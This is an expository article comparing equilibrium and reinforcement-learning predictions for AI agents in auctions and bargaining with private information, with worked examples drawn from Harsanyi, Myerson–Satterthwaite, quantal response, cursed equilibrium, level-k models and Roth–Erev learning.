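# Equilibrium or reinforcement learning: which better describes AI agents in games with private information?

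## What has to be predicted: hidden information, and three kinds of AI player

Two companies each send a software agent to bid for the same lot of used servers. Each agent submits one sealed bid, and the higher bidder wins and pays what it bid. The first agent has its own company's valuation of the lot, $80, but not the other company's. The second agent does not have the $80 figure. How much will each agent bid?

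Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, treats this as a game with private information, in which one player knows something that affects the payoffs and another does not. In bargaining, for example, the seller knows the lowest price it would take but the buyer does not, and in poker, players see only their own cards. Economists have two main ways of predicting play. One assumes that each player's choice is already a good response to the others' choices, and the other assumes that players repeat choices that have worked well. Economists developed both mainly to explain people and firms, and how well either fits software depends a good deal on how that software works.

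### Types, strategies and Harsanyi's lottery

A player's *type* is the private information it holds in a given game. In the server auction, the first agent's type is its value, $80. A *strategy* is a rule that assigns an action to every type the player might have, such as "bid half the value". The rule has to cover every type, even when the agent knows its own value and bids only once, because its rival doesn't know that value and has to consider what the agent would do at each value it might hold.

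A *best response* is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what a player believes about the others. Suppose bids are in whole dollars and the first agent, which values the lot at $80, expects its rival to bid either $20 or $40 with equal probability. A bid of $21 wins half the time and earns $59 when it wins, so its expected payoff is $29.50. A bid of $41 always wins and earns $39, which makes it the best response. If the agent valued the lot at only $50, the expected payoffs would be $14.50 and $9, and the best response would be $21. The best response also depends on the agent's beliefs. If the agent valued the lot at $80 but thought the rival was four times as likely to bid $20 as $40, a bid of $21 would have an expected payoff of $47.20 and would beat $41.

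It is hard to say where those beliefs come from. The rival's bid depends on what the rival believes the first agent's value is, so the first agent has to form a belief about that belief, the rival has to form a belief about the first agent's, and so on. The economist Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed this endless regress for the theory's slow progress up to then.

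Harsanyi got rid of the regress by treating what a player doesn't know as the result of a random draw. Before play begins, chance (game theorists say "nature") draws a type for every player from a probability distribution, the *prior*, which all the players know. Each player then sees only its own type. If the prior gives each company a value of $50 or $80 with equal odds, the first agent no longer has to wonder what its rival suspects about its value, because both know the odds. An auction then has the same form as a hand of poker, where everyone knows the rules and the make-up of the deck but nobody sees the other player's cards. Harsanyi had replaced *incomplete* information (ignorance of the rules or the payoffs) with *imperfect* information (ignorance of an earlier move), which game theorists had already studied at length.

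In Harsanyi's own example, two firms compete on price, and neither knows the other's costs or financial resources. He models this with four random draws, two for each firm. One determines the firm's costs and resources, and the other determines how much it finds out about its rival. A type therefore covers what a player knows as well as what it stands to earn, so a bidding agent with good data on its rivals is a different type from an agent with the same value and no data. The draws can also depend on one another. If both companies value the servers by looking at the same resale market, a high value for one is evidence of a high value for the other, and each agent should adjust its beliefs accordingly.

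The construction requires the strong assumption that the players' beliefs are mutually consistent, meaning that they can all be derived from a single distribution, the shared prior, by conditioning it on what each player knows about itself. Two agents built on different sales records could easily violate this assumption. Harsanyi also treated inconsistent beliefs in a later part of the work, but a shared prior is the usual assumption, and the standard equilibrium prediction depends on it.

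We can also picture the lottery as drawing the players themselves from populations of possible players with different costs, resources and information, which suits software rather well. On an auction site, the population would be all the bidding agents that might turn up, and the prior would be the mix of values and data among them. Harsanyi described an outside observer who has all the information common to the players and none that is private to any of them. This observer knows how likely each combination of types is, but not which one will occur. Someone forecasting an auction from the site's general statistics is in roughly the same position.

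### Two descriptions of the same bidder

The first description uses a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, which is a strategy for each player such that no type of any player could gain by acting differently, given the shared prior and the other players' strategies. To predict the first agent's bid, an analyst uses the prior, but not the agent's past, to find strategies that are best responses to one another, then takes the bid that the agent's strategy prescribes for a value of $80.

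It is less obvious why we should expect players to reach an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, note that common knowledge of rationality is not enough to produce one. Outside two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, players also need some way to coordinate their expectations of each other. Experience is an obvious candidate, which is one reason economists interested in equilibrium also study learning.

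The second description, a *reinforcement model*, uses only players' past experience. An action becomes more likely the more it has earned when used. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, took the idea from psychology, where the "law of effect" (choices that led to good outcomes tend to recur) goes back at least to Edward Thorndike's work of 1898. Their players start with some propensity towards each strategy. After every round, they add what they earned to the propensity of the strategy they used, and they choose strategies with higher propensities more often.

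In the server auction, an agent following this model bids $41, wins, earns $39, and becomes more likely to bid $41 again. If it bids $21 and loses, it earns nothing and becomes no more likely to bid $21 again. It needs no prior and no beliefs about its rival, and need not even know that a rival exists. It may move gradually towards the best response, or it may keep bidding $45 for a long time because that bid happened to win early on. Roth and Erev wanted a model that used only what players could observe. A player whose offer is refused does not learn which other offers would have been accepted, and a losing bidder often does not learn which other bids would have won.

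Private information makes it harder to say what a player learns from a successful bid. If a bidder profits from bidding $41 on a lot worth $80 to them, the lesson could be "bid $41", "bid $41 when the lot is worth $80", or "bid about half the value". These lead to different bids the next time the lot is worth $50. Fudenberg and Levine regard the question of "what is reinforced" as the difficulty with reinforcement models in general. A modeler has to guess the answer for a person, but can find it in the code of a simple algorithm.

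*Belief-based learning* lies between equilibrium and reinforcement learning. A player forecasts its opponents' actions from their past actions and plays a best response to the forecast. The player therefore learns from experience, as in reinforcement learning, but still chooses a best response, as in equilibrium.

### Two meanings of "reinforcement learning"

The term "reinforcement learning" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In AI, it is a family of methods for producing a capable system, which acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. In behavioural game theory, it is a hypothesis about how players change their behaviour as they play. The computer scientists Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) mention this difference in a footnote in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, but their main complaint is broader.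 They argue that researchers conflate several different projects, including describing how people learn, computing equilibria by letting simulated players adapt, and designing agents that earn high payoffs.

The difference matters a great deal for prediction. Suppose developers train a poker program by reinforcement learning over millions of hands, then freeze it. The program later bluffs and loses a big pot. A reinforcement model in the psychological sense predicts that it will become less likely to bluff in that spot and more likely to make choices that have won money. But the program's tendency to bluff there stays the same, because its parameters no longer change in response to play.

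Reinforcement learning may even have pushed the agent towards equilibrium play. Shoham and colleagues report a proof by Michael Littman and Csaba Szepesvári that one reinforcement learning algorithm, playing against itself, converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. An agent can therefore be trained by reinforcement learning and still play an equilibrium. The proof assumes that the algorithm never stops exploring and that the players can see the state of play, so it does not settle what happens in poker. But it does show that the training method is poor evidence of how an agent behaves. It is just as possible that a system developed without reinforcement learning would shift towards whatever has just worked.

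### Three kinds of AI player

What helps more is to ask what can change in an agent between one round and the next.

Some agents keep learning while they trade. The standard example is *Q-learning*, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each action's value and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. After each auction, it moves its estimate for the bid it just made partway towards what that bid earned, which may change its next bid. The two meanings of reinforcement learning are closest here, because the engineer's algorithm is still running during play. In its basic form, the algorithm treats other players as part of the environment. Shoham and colleagues observe that this is defensible while the others' behaviour stays the same but can fail once they adapt, as they normally do when two such agents trade in the same market.

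Other agents do all their learning beforehand, typically through *self-play* (training against copies of themselves), and then play a fixed strategy. Poker programs are the leading example. A fixed strategy may include random choices, such as bluffing a certain fraction of the time, so the agent's play can be unpredictable from hand to hand even though the odds of each choice stay the same. Since these agents don't learn during play, the useful question is how close their strategy is to equilibrium.

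Language models fit neither description. Developers set a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, during training, and in ordinary use the weights do not change while it bargains. The model can still change its play in response to a record of earlier rounds, if the operator puts one in the prompt. This is called *in-context adaptation*. If the operator leaves the history out, the model plays round fifty as if it were round one. Its training data presumably included a lot of writing on auctions and negotiation, so its first bid might follow the textbook or confidently misapply it.

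Real systems can mix these kinds. If a company retrains its language model each month on that month's negotiations, the agent stays fixed within the month and learns slowly across months.

### The path and the resting point

Predicting how even a single agent will play can mean predicting its *path*, the sequence of bids from the first auction onwards, or its *resting point*, the behaviour it eventually settles into, if it settles. Equilibrium is naturally a claim about the resting point. A reinforcement model describes the path, which may or may not lead to the equilibrium. Both can be right about the same market, or one can be right about the fifth auction and the other about the five-thousandth.

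Roth and Erev argued that the path of learning matters as well as its endpoint, just as the difference between granite and sandstone explains which coasts have cliffs today, even though all coasts may eventually turn to sand. In one of their experiments, nine buyers competed to buy from a single seller. In the other, one person proposed how to split a sum and a second could only accept or refuse. Their benchmark equilibrium gives nearly everything to one player in both games. Within ten rounds the buyers had reached it, while the people splitting a sum had hardly moved towards it. Simple reinforcement models reproduced both patterns, and versions with quite different long-run predictions agreed over the rounds the experiments covered. Neither game involved hidden types, so these results are evidence about learning in general and don't settle the question for auctions or poker.

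*A Simple Test of Learning Theory* describes an experiment in which fixed pairs of people repeatedly played games whose only equilibrium requires both sides to randomise. Average play was close to equilibrium, but the averages hid strong cycles in the players' choices. Equilibrium would have predicted the overall frequencies well, but an analyst trying to beat a particular player in the next round would have done better to study the cycle.

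Where play settles also depends on whether the same agents keep meeting. In a large anonymous market, an agent has little reason to care how today's bid affects a rival it may never meet again. When the same two agents meet every day, each can shape the other's future play, and Fudenberg and Levine take the equilibrium of the whole repeated game as the natural benchmark. Shoham and colleagues give a small example in which one action gives a player a higher payoff in any single round, whatever the opponent does. Using it every time leads an attentive opponent to a reply that leaves the player with 2, while sticking to the other action in effect teaches the opponent a different reply that gives the player 3. Two bidding agents that meet daily could influence each other in the same way, whether or not anyone designed them to.

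Different people need to predict different things. An auction designer choosing between two sets of rules wants to know what level the bids will settle at and how long that will take, because revenue lost in the meantime isn't recovered. A firm that delegates its bargaining to an agent cares more about the next counteroffer and whether the other side's agent is learning. The firm can probe a fixed agent with low offers at little risk, but every concession to a learning agent rewards it for holding out. A regulator who sees two algorithms setting high prices has to judge whether those prices are temporary while the algorithms learn or will persist.

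## Working out what equilibrium predicts

Finding a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of a simple auction takes a few lines of algebra. Bargaining games are harder to solve, and they often have so many equilibria that assuming equilibrium barely narrows down the price.

### The definition at work in an auction

Take a game with two players. Their strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if, for each player and for every type t that the player could have, the action a that its strategy prescribes for t maximises

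Σ p(t′ | t) × u(a, s(t′); t, t′)

Here t′ is the rival's type, and the sum runs over all possible rival types. The term p(t′ | t) is the probability the player assigns to rival type t′ after conditioning the prior on its own type, t. The rival's strategy s turns t′ into an action, and u is the player's payoff. When types vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum. The player knows the rival's strategy but not the rival's type, so it can work out only the probability of facing each bid.

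In the server auction, suppose each company's value for the lot is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100, whatever the other's value is. It helps to measure money in hundreds of dollars, so that values are uniform between 0 and 1 and the first agent's value v is 0.8. Now guess that the rival always bids half its value. A bid of b beats the rival whenever the rival's value is below 2b, which has probability 2b as long as b is at most 0.5. (A bid of 0.5 already wins for certain, so there is no reason to go higher.) The agent's expected payoff is its profit from winning times its chance of winning:

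(v − b) × 2b

A higher bid raises the chance of winning but lowers the profit from winning. The derivative of expected profit, 2v − 4b, is zero at b = v/2, so bidding half is the best response to a rival who bids half. The same reasoning applies to the rival, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. The agent with the $80 valuation bids $40, wins 80% of the time and has an expected profit of $32.

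The equilibrium bid depends heavily on the number of bidders and the prior over values. With n bidders, each bids (n − 1)/n of its value, so four extra rivals would raise the $80 agent's bid from $40 to about $67. If high values are more common, so that the probability of a value below w is w² instead of w, two bidders each bid two-thirds of their value and the $80 agent bids about $53.

The equilibrium prediction also depends on the bidders' objective. Suppose values are uniform again, but both bidders are cautious, maximising the expected square root of their profit. They also bid two-thirds of their value, so someone who sees a bid of $53 can't tell whether the bidder expects strong rivals or dislikes risk. If the bidder is software, it may be possible to look up its objective, but an operator who adds "try hard not to lose this lot" to a prompt may have changed the payoffs unintentionally.

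### Splitting the difference

In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed a game between a buyer and a seller, whereas both players in the auction were on the same side of the market. In this game, called a sealed-bid double auction, the buyer submits a sealed bid and the seller a sealed ask. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Otherwise, there is no deal.

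Suppose the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c (the least it would accept) are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. There is an equilibrium with these linear strategies:

- The buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12.
- The seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4.

To check the buyer's side, suppose the seller follows its rule. Its asks are then spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12, so a bid of b in that range is high enough with probability (3/2)(b − 1/4). When they do trade, the ask is on average halfway between 1/4 and b, which makes the average price 3b/4 + 1/16. The buyer's expected payoff is

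(3/2)(b − 1/4) × (v − 3b/4 − 1/16)

and setting the derivative to zero gives b = 2v/3 + 1/12. The seller's rule follows in the same way.

A buyer who values the servers at $80 bids $61.67. A seller with a cost of $50 asks $58.33, and they trade at $60. But a seller with a cost of $60 asks $65, so they don't trade, even though a trade would have created $20 of value. In general, the bid reaches the ask only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4, which is $25 in this example.

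Trade would benefit both sides whenever v is above c. This happens half the time, with an average gap of 1/3 between v and c, so trade could create at most 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 per meeting on average. In the linear equilibrium, the two sides trade with probability 9/32 and the average gap when they trade is 1/2, so trade creates 9/32 × 1/2 = 9/64 per meeting, about 84% of the maximum. Nearly half of the beneficial trades don't happen, but those are the ones with the smallest gains.

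The equilibrium puts few limits on the bids of players who never trade. A buyer with a value below $25 can't profitably meet even the lowest ask, so any bid that keeps it out of a trade does equally well. Strange bids of this kind are not evidence against the prediction.

### Why two good bargainers can miss a good deal

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that no alternative to the split-the-difference rule can completely fix the problem of lost deals. Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent, each can fall anywhere in some interval, and the two intervals overlap. Then no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the two trade exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost, unless an outsider puts in money or some type of buyer or seller expects to lose by taking part.

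The uniform case shows why. If a procedure always produces the right trades, a buyer with value 0.80 trades 80% of the time. A buyer with value 0.81 could copy that buyer, get the same deals, and be 0.01 better off in each. To prevent this, the procedure must give the 0.81 buyer about 0.008 more expected profit than the 0.80 buyer. Adding up these differences from value 0 shows that a buyer with value v must expect a profit of at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same argument, sellers also need 1/6 on average. Together they need 1/3, but trade creates an average of only 1/6, so an outsider would have to contribute the other 1/6 per meeting, on average.

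The theorem covers every bargaining procedure, including long exchanges of offers, because of the *revelation principle*. Given any equilibrium of any procedure, we could build a machine to which each side reports its type, and which then plays that side's equilibrium strategy for it and produces the same outcome. Neither side would gain by lying, since the machine would then play another type's strategy, which the side could have played in the original game without gaining. So we only need to study procedures in which honest reporting is an equilibrium.

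Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that, with uniformly distributed values, no equilibrium of any voluntary procedure creates more value than the linear equilibrium. A broker who controls the trade and maximizes its own profit creates less value, because it arranges a deal only when the gap is at least 1/2.

A failed negotiation is therefore weak evidence that an AI agent bargains badly, because two agents that walk away from a $20 gain may both be playing the best equilibrium available.

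But the assumption that values can fall anywhere in an interval matters for test design. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's counterexample, the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, with equal odds. If the price is fixed at 2 and either side may refuse, every worthwhile trade takes place. A benchmark that gives each agent only two possible values could therefore have an efficient equilibrium, and missed deals would then be harder to explain as equilibrium play.

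### Too many equilibria

The double auction has many equilibria besides the linear one. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two infinite families for uniformly distributed values, one with smooth strategies and one with step functions, in which a player uses only a few different bids. The value these equilibria create ranges from the best achievable to nothing.

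The simplest step function has a single price, such as $50. A buyer bids $50 if its value is at least that and $0 otherwise, and a seller asks $50 if its cost is no higher than that and $100 otherwise. A buyer with a value of $80 has no reason to change its bid. A higher bid below $100 would raise the price without winning any extra trades, and a lower bid would lose the deal. *Learning equilibrium in bilateral bargaining games* (Bichler, Kohring and colleagues, 2022) notes that any price strictly between the two ends of the range works. In another equilibrium, buyers always bid $0 and sellers always ask $100, so nobody trades.

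| Equilibrium | Bid by a buyer with a value of $80 | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear strategies | $61.67 | 84% |
| Single price of $50 | $50 | 75% |
| Single price of $20 | $20 | 48% |
| Single price of $90 | $0 | 27% |
| No trade | $0 | 0% |

Every bid from $0 to $80 by this buyer belongs to some equilibrium, so the theory can hardly fail if an analyst sees the bid before choosing the equilibrium. The analyst has to say in advance which equilibrium to expect, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which. The linear equilibrium is a reasonable choice because it creates the most value, and people's bids in the experiments in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* were broadly consistent with it. But a list price or last week's price could easily lead both sides to a single-price equilibrium instead. The analyst has to run a pair of learning algorithms to find out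 which equilibrium they reach.

An analyst can test for equilibrium without choosing a particular one. The analyst records both agents' strategies and calculates how much each could gain by switching to its best response against the other. If neither could gain more than a small amount ε, the strategies form what Bichler and colleagues call an ε-Bayes-Nash equilibrium. Even in the double auction, this test can rule out some strategies. If all buyers bid according to the $50 equilibrium while sellers ask according to the $60 one, they would fail the test badly because they would never trade.

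When priors are not uniform, an equilibrium can be difficult to find. In the double auction, the conditions for smooth equilibrium strategies become a system of non-linear differential equations, and Bichler and colleagues report that no general method solves it exactly. In practice, the equilibrium prediction for a realistic market is often a numerical approximation of one equilibrium, and there may be others.

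### When players move in turn

In most negotiations players see each other's moves, and Bayesian Nash equilibrium then permits empty threats. Suppose the buyer makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer, with values and costs uniform between $0 and $100 as before. The seller's strategy is to refuse anything below $75, whatever its cost. If buyers expect this, those with values above $75 offer $75 and the rest make no offer. The seller never has to turn down a profitable offer, so it loses nothing by making the threat, and the strategies are an equilibrium. But if a buyer did offer $50, a seller with a cost of $30 would do better to accept.

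*Perfect Bayesian equilibrium* rules this out by specifying beliefs as well as strategies. At every point where a player moves, it must have a belief about the other player's type, and its strategy from then on must be a best response given that belief. Players must also update their beliefs by Bayes' rule after each move they observe, wherever the rule applies. In the take-it-or-leave-it game, this means the seller accepts any offer above its cost. A buyer with value v, in hundreds of dollars, chooses the offer b that maximises (v − b) × b, which is v/2, so the buyer with the $80 valuation offers $40.

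Updating matters when there is a second round. Suppose the seller knows that the buyer's value is $80, the buyer can make one more offer after a refusal, and the delay shrinks both sides' gains by 20%. In equilibrium, the buyer opens at $44. Sellers with costs below $20 accept, and the others wait. After a refusal, the buyer concludes that the seller's cost is between $20 and $100 and raises its offer to $50, the offer b that maximises (80 − b) × (b − 20).

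The cut-off is $20 because a seller with that cost makes $24 by accepting now or $30 by waiting, which is worth the same $24 after discounting for the delay. A seller with a cost of $30 would make $14 now but the equivalent of $16 by waiting, so it is right to refuse the offer, even though the offer is profitable and refusing it might look like a mistake. The extra round lowers the buyer's expected profit to $14.40, from $16 with a single final offer. The buyer would like to promise never to improve its offer, but once the seller has refused, the buyer no longer wants to keep that promise.

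Bayes' rule doesn't determine what a player should believe after a move that has zero probability in equilibrium. Suppose a seller knows whether its servers are faulty, and in equilibrium every seller asks $90. If a buyer then sees an ask of $70, perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows it to believe almost anything, including that only sellers of faulty servers ask $70. A buyer with that belief would refuse, which is why nobody asks $70. This freedom often produces many equilibria, some of them implausible. It also complicates testing AI agents, because an agent may well make an offer that no equilibrium player would make, and the theory may then put few limits on how its opponent should respond.

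### Allowing for mistakes

So far, we have assumed that players always choose their best action. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) relaxes this assumption. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, players sometimes choose worse actions but choose better ones more often, and they expect others to do the same.

The usual version uses the logit rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(λ × expected payoff). The precision λ measures how sharply the player responds to differences in payoff. The example here is again the first-price auction, where the agent's value is 0.8 and the rival bids half its own value. To keep the arithmetic short, the agent chooses among only three bids and λ is 10.

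| Bid | Expected payoff | exp(10 × payoff) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 11.0 | 26% |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 24.5 | 57% |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 7.4 | 17% |

The agent makes the equilibrium bid of 0.4 only a little more than half the time. It bids too low more often than too high, because bidding too low reduces its payoff less. With a precision of 0 it would choose each bid a third of the time, and with a precision of 50 it would choose 0.4 about 98% of the time. Precision also depends on the units of the payoffs. If we measured payoffs in dollars instead of hundreds of dollars, the same behaviour would have a precision of 0.1, so we can compare precisions from different experiments only if their payoffs are on the same scale.

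The table is only one step of the calculation, because it assumes a rival who never makes mistakes. In a quantal response equilibrium, the rival is noisy too. The rival's noise changes the agent's chance of winning with each bid, which changes the agent's own probabilities, and these in turn affect the rival. The equilibrium is a fixed point of this process, a set of probabilities that stays the same when every player responds to it. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, illustrate how to look for one by starting with completely random play, calculating the noisy responses, then the responses to those, and so on until the probabilities settle.

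The fixed point can be far from what you would get by adding a little noise to the ordinary equilibrium. Goeree and colleagues describe a game in which two firms choose prices between 60 and 160. The lower-priced firm sells one unit, and the higher-priced firm has to match the lower price and sells only a fraction of a unit. Each firm wants to undercut the other, so the only ordinary equilibrium is a price of 60, whatever the fraction. But if the fraction is 0.8, being undercut costs little, so a firm that expects the other to set some high prices by mistake has good reason to raise its own, which encourages the other to go higher still. Quantal response equilibrium, with a precision taken from an earlier experiment on a different game, predicted an average price of 128 when the fraction was 0.8 and 78 when it was 0.2. People's prices averaged 121 and just under 70.

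Quantal response equilibrium still requires players to have correct beliefs about how often others choose each action, including how often they make mistakes. The logit version fails if an agent regularly prefers a worse action to a better one. If the agent in the table bid 0.6 more often than 0.4, no positive precision could explain it. In real auctions, the costs of bidding too high and too low vary, so the errors should vary with them. *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Overbidding in Private-Value Auctions* (2002) tests this experimentally and reports that overbidding depended on its cost relative to that of underbidding, although the version of the model that closely tracked the bids also assumed that bidders were risk-averse.

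The more general theory is much harder to refute. It explains mistakes by adding a random error to the payoff of each action. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that some choice of errors can fit any pattern of behaviour in a single game in which every action has some chance of being chosen. Suppose one action pays 1 and another pays 2, and the error on the worse action is usually +2 but occasionally so negative that it averages zero. The player will then usually choose the worse action. Goeree and colleagues reply that applied work assumes independent errors with the same distribution for every action, which rules out such errors. That seems a fair defence of the logit version, but a good fit in one game is not very impressive when the analyst chose the precision λ to fit that game. Estimating λ in one auction and using it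 to predict another is much more convincing.

### The winner's curse

Sometimes a player draws the wrong conclusion from what others do. Suppose several firms bid for an oil field that is worth the same to all of them, and each has its own rough estimate of that value. The firm with the highest estimate will tend to win, and the highest of several estimates is likely to be too high. A firm that ignores this will bid too much and may lose money on average when it wins, which is known as the *winner's curse*. Thaler (1988) describes auctions of jars worth $8.00 in which people's average estimate was only $5.13, yet the average winning bid was $10.01.

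Samuelson and Bazerman ran experiments with a takeover game that produces the same mistake with just one buyer and one seller. A firm is worth v to its owner and 1.5v to the buyer, where v is uniformly distributed between 0 and 100. Only the owner knows v. The buyer makes one offer, and the owner accepts if it is above v.

Trade would always create value, but the buyer should offer 0. If the buyer offers 60, the owner accepts only when the firm is worth less than 60 to the owner, and the average value of such firms to their owner is 30. The firm is then worth 45 on average to the buyer, who has paid 60. An offer of b buys a firm worth 0.75b to the buyer on average, so every positive offer has an expected loss.

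Now suppose the buyer knows how often owners accept each offer but ignores the connection between accepting and having a bad firm. It thinks that an offer of b succeeds with probability b/100 and gets an average firm, which is worth 75 to it. It therefore maximises

(b/100) × (75 − b)

and offers 37.5, expecting to make about 14 on average. In fact the owner accepts 37.5% of the time, and the buyer then loses 9.375, so its average loss is about 3.5.

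*Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) builds a general theory from this mistake. Players in a *cursed equilibrium* correctly predict how often others take each action, but underestimate how much those actions depend on private information. A number χ between 0 and 1 measures the mistake. Each player acts as if, with probability χ, the others play their average mix of actions regardless of their type, and otherwise follow their true strategies. When χ is 0, the result is Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and when χ is 1, players are "fully cursed", like the buyer who offers 37.5. A buyer with χ = 0.5 offers 30, much closer to the fully cursed offer than to the rational one.

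Eyster and Rabin suggest that players might end up fully cursed if they see many past bids but never learn what the bidders knew or how much the winners eventually made. These players would have a good idea of how others bid but no idea why. An AI agent trained on auction logs that record bids but not values would be in much the same position.

Cursed equilibrium still assumes that players best-respond to their mistaken beliefs and know how often others take each action overall. When a player's payoff doesn't depend on what others know, it makes the same prediction as ordinary equilibrium. In the original server auction, each company's value is its own, so even a fully cursed agent with the $80 valuation bids $40. Running more of these auctions therefore wouldn't show whether an agent is prone to the winner's curse.

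The takeover game gives much sharper tests. In the version above, a cursed buyer should never offer more than 37.5, and Eyster and Rabin acknowledge that people tended to offer more than that. If the firm is instead worth 3v to the buyer, the rational offer is 100, because raising the offer attracts better firms and the gain in value exceeds the increase in price. A fully cursed buyer overlooks this improvement in quality and offers only 75, whereas an agent that is just too eager to buy would not offer less than the rational amount. If the firm is worth only 0.5v to the buyer, a fully cursed buyer still offers 12.5, even though trade could never create value. Eyster and Rabin thought behaviour like this somewhat unlikely.

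In *The Winner's Curse in a Takeover Game with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, Tan (2025) applies a version of cursed equilibrium for games with several moves to a case where both sides have private information. Tan finds that how much information the players convey and how efficiently they trade depend on the stakes and on how unequal their information is.

### Thinking a few steps ahead

*Level-k* models drop the assumption that players predict each other correctly. A level-0 player follows some simple rule, such as bidding at random, and each higher level best-responds to the level below. Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Level-k Auctions*, argued that this could explain both the winner's curse and some overbidding in auctions where each bidder has its own value. Players still understand the rules and choose exact best responses, but have too simple a picture of their rivals. In our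 two-bidder auction, a level-1 agent faces random bids between 0 and 1, so it maximises (v − b) × b and bids half its value. Every higher level does the same. These are also the equilibrium bids, so we can't tell from them how the agent reasons. Rasooly (2022), in *Going... going... wrong*, therefore tested people in auctions where the two theories predict different bids, including one in which everybody pays their bid whether or not they win. In that auction, levels 1 to 3 bid almost nothing, but people bid much more, and equilibrium predicted their bids better. The level-k model typically fit the data only if people were assumed to reason 30 to 35 steps ahead, and their estimated levels were almost unrelated to their levels in another game. Results like these are strong evidence against level-k as an account of bidding, although it may do better elsewhere.

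An agent can make noisy choices and have mistaken beliefs at the same time. In the common-value auction experiment in *Quantal response and nonequilibrium beliefs explain overbidding in maximum-value auctions*, quantal response predicted the data more closely when combined with either cursed or level-k beliefs than it did alone.

The mistake may also come from trouble with the conditional probabilities themselves, rather than with imagining what another player knows. Crawford and Iriberri discuss an experiment that suggests this. Charness and Levin replaced the other player in a takeover game with a "robot" that posed the same mathematical problem, and people still fell for the winner's curse. The same test is easy to run on an AI agent. If the agent offers 37.5 both to an owner and to a machine that accepts whenever a hidden random number is below the offer, a better model of its opponents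 is unlikely to help.

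## Working out what a learning model predicts

An analyst can compute an equilibrium before anyone has bid, but a learning model also needs a history of what the player did, what it earned and sometimes what it saw its rival do. Two learning models can predict different bids from the same history.

For example, a bidder values an item at 8 and may bid 2, 4 or 6 in each of three rounds. It wins if its bid is higher than its only rival's, and then pays what it bid. It bids 4, 2 and 4, while the rival bids 3, 1 and 5. The last three columns show what each possible bid earned or would have earned.

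| Round | Own bid | Rival's bid | Payoff of 2 | Payoff of 4 | Payoff of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The bidder therefore earned 4, then 6, then nothing. What will it bid next?

### Repeating what paid

In Roth and Erev's basic model, the player has a propensity q for each action. If it uses action k and earns x, then

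new q(k) = q(k) + x

and the other propensities stay as they were. The probability of each action is its share of the total. If all three propensities start at 1, they end at 7 for the bid of 2, 5 for the bid of 4 and 1 for the bid of 6. The model predicts a bid of 2 with probability 54%, 4 with probability 38% and 6 with probability 8%. A bid of 6 would have won every round, but the bidder never tried it, so its propensity has not moved.

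Larger starting propensities slow learning. If each had been 10, they would have ended at 16, 14 and 10, and the probability of bidding 2 would be only 40%. Roth and Erev mostly used starting propensities that summed to 10, about the size of the payoffs in their games. Switching payoffs from dollars to cents without rescaling the starting propensities makes the model learn much faster. Learning slows with experience, because the total of the propensities keeps growing and each new payoff is a smaller part of it.

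Roth and Erev tried three additions to the basic model:

- *Forgetting* multiplies every propensity by a number slightly below 1 after each round. With their value of 0.999, the total levels off at about 1,000 times the average payoff per round, and from then on learning no longer slows down.
- *Experimentation* gives part of each payoff to neighbouring actions. If that part is 10%, the first win adds 3.6 to the bid of 4 and 0.2 to each of its neighbours. The bid of 2 has only one neighbour, so its win adds 5.7 to itself and 0.3 to the bid of 4. The three propensities end at 6.9, 4.9 and 1.2.
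- A *cutoff* permanently removes any action whose probability falls below some level, such as 1%. If our bidder had bid 4 and won in each of the first 25 rounds, the other two bids would have disappeared, however good they were.

Erev and Roth (1998), in *Predicting How People Play Games*, later found that forgetting and experimentation improved the model's predictions.

An older kind of reinforcement model changes the probabilities directly. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a player that earns x from an action with probability p raises that probability by x(1 − p) and cuts each of the others by a fraction x. On average, an action's probability changes by p times the difference between its average payoff and the player's overall average. Biologists call this the replicator equation and use it to describe how successful strategies spread through a population. Börgers and Sarin (1997),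 in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that a learning model of this type converges to the replicator equation in a continuous-time limit. An analyst can use the equation to calculate the general direction of learning without simulating many random histories. If our rival goes on bidding 1, 3 and 5 equally often, the bids of 2, 4 and 6 earn 2, 2.67 and 2 on average. Starting from equal probabilities, the probability of bidding 4 should rise, so the lead of 2 after three rounds is luck.

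### Forecasting the rival

Fictitious play is the standard model of belief-based learning. In it, a player expects the rival to make each bid as often as it has so far. After three rounds, our bidder expects 1, 3 or 5 with equal probability. The expected payoffs are the same 2, 2.67 and 2, so it bids 4.

Fictitious play's prediction does not depend on the bidder's own past bids. If the bidder had bid 6 in all three rounds, fictitious play would still predict a bid of 4. Reinforcement would have ended with weights of 1, 1 and 7, and would predict another bid of 6 with probability 78%.

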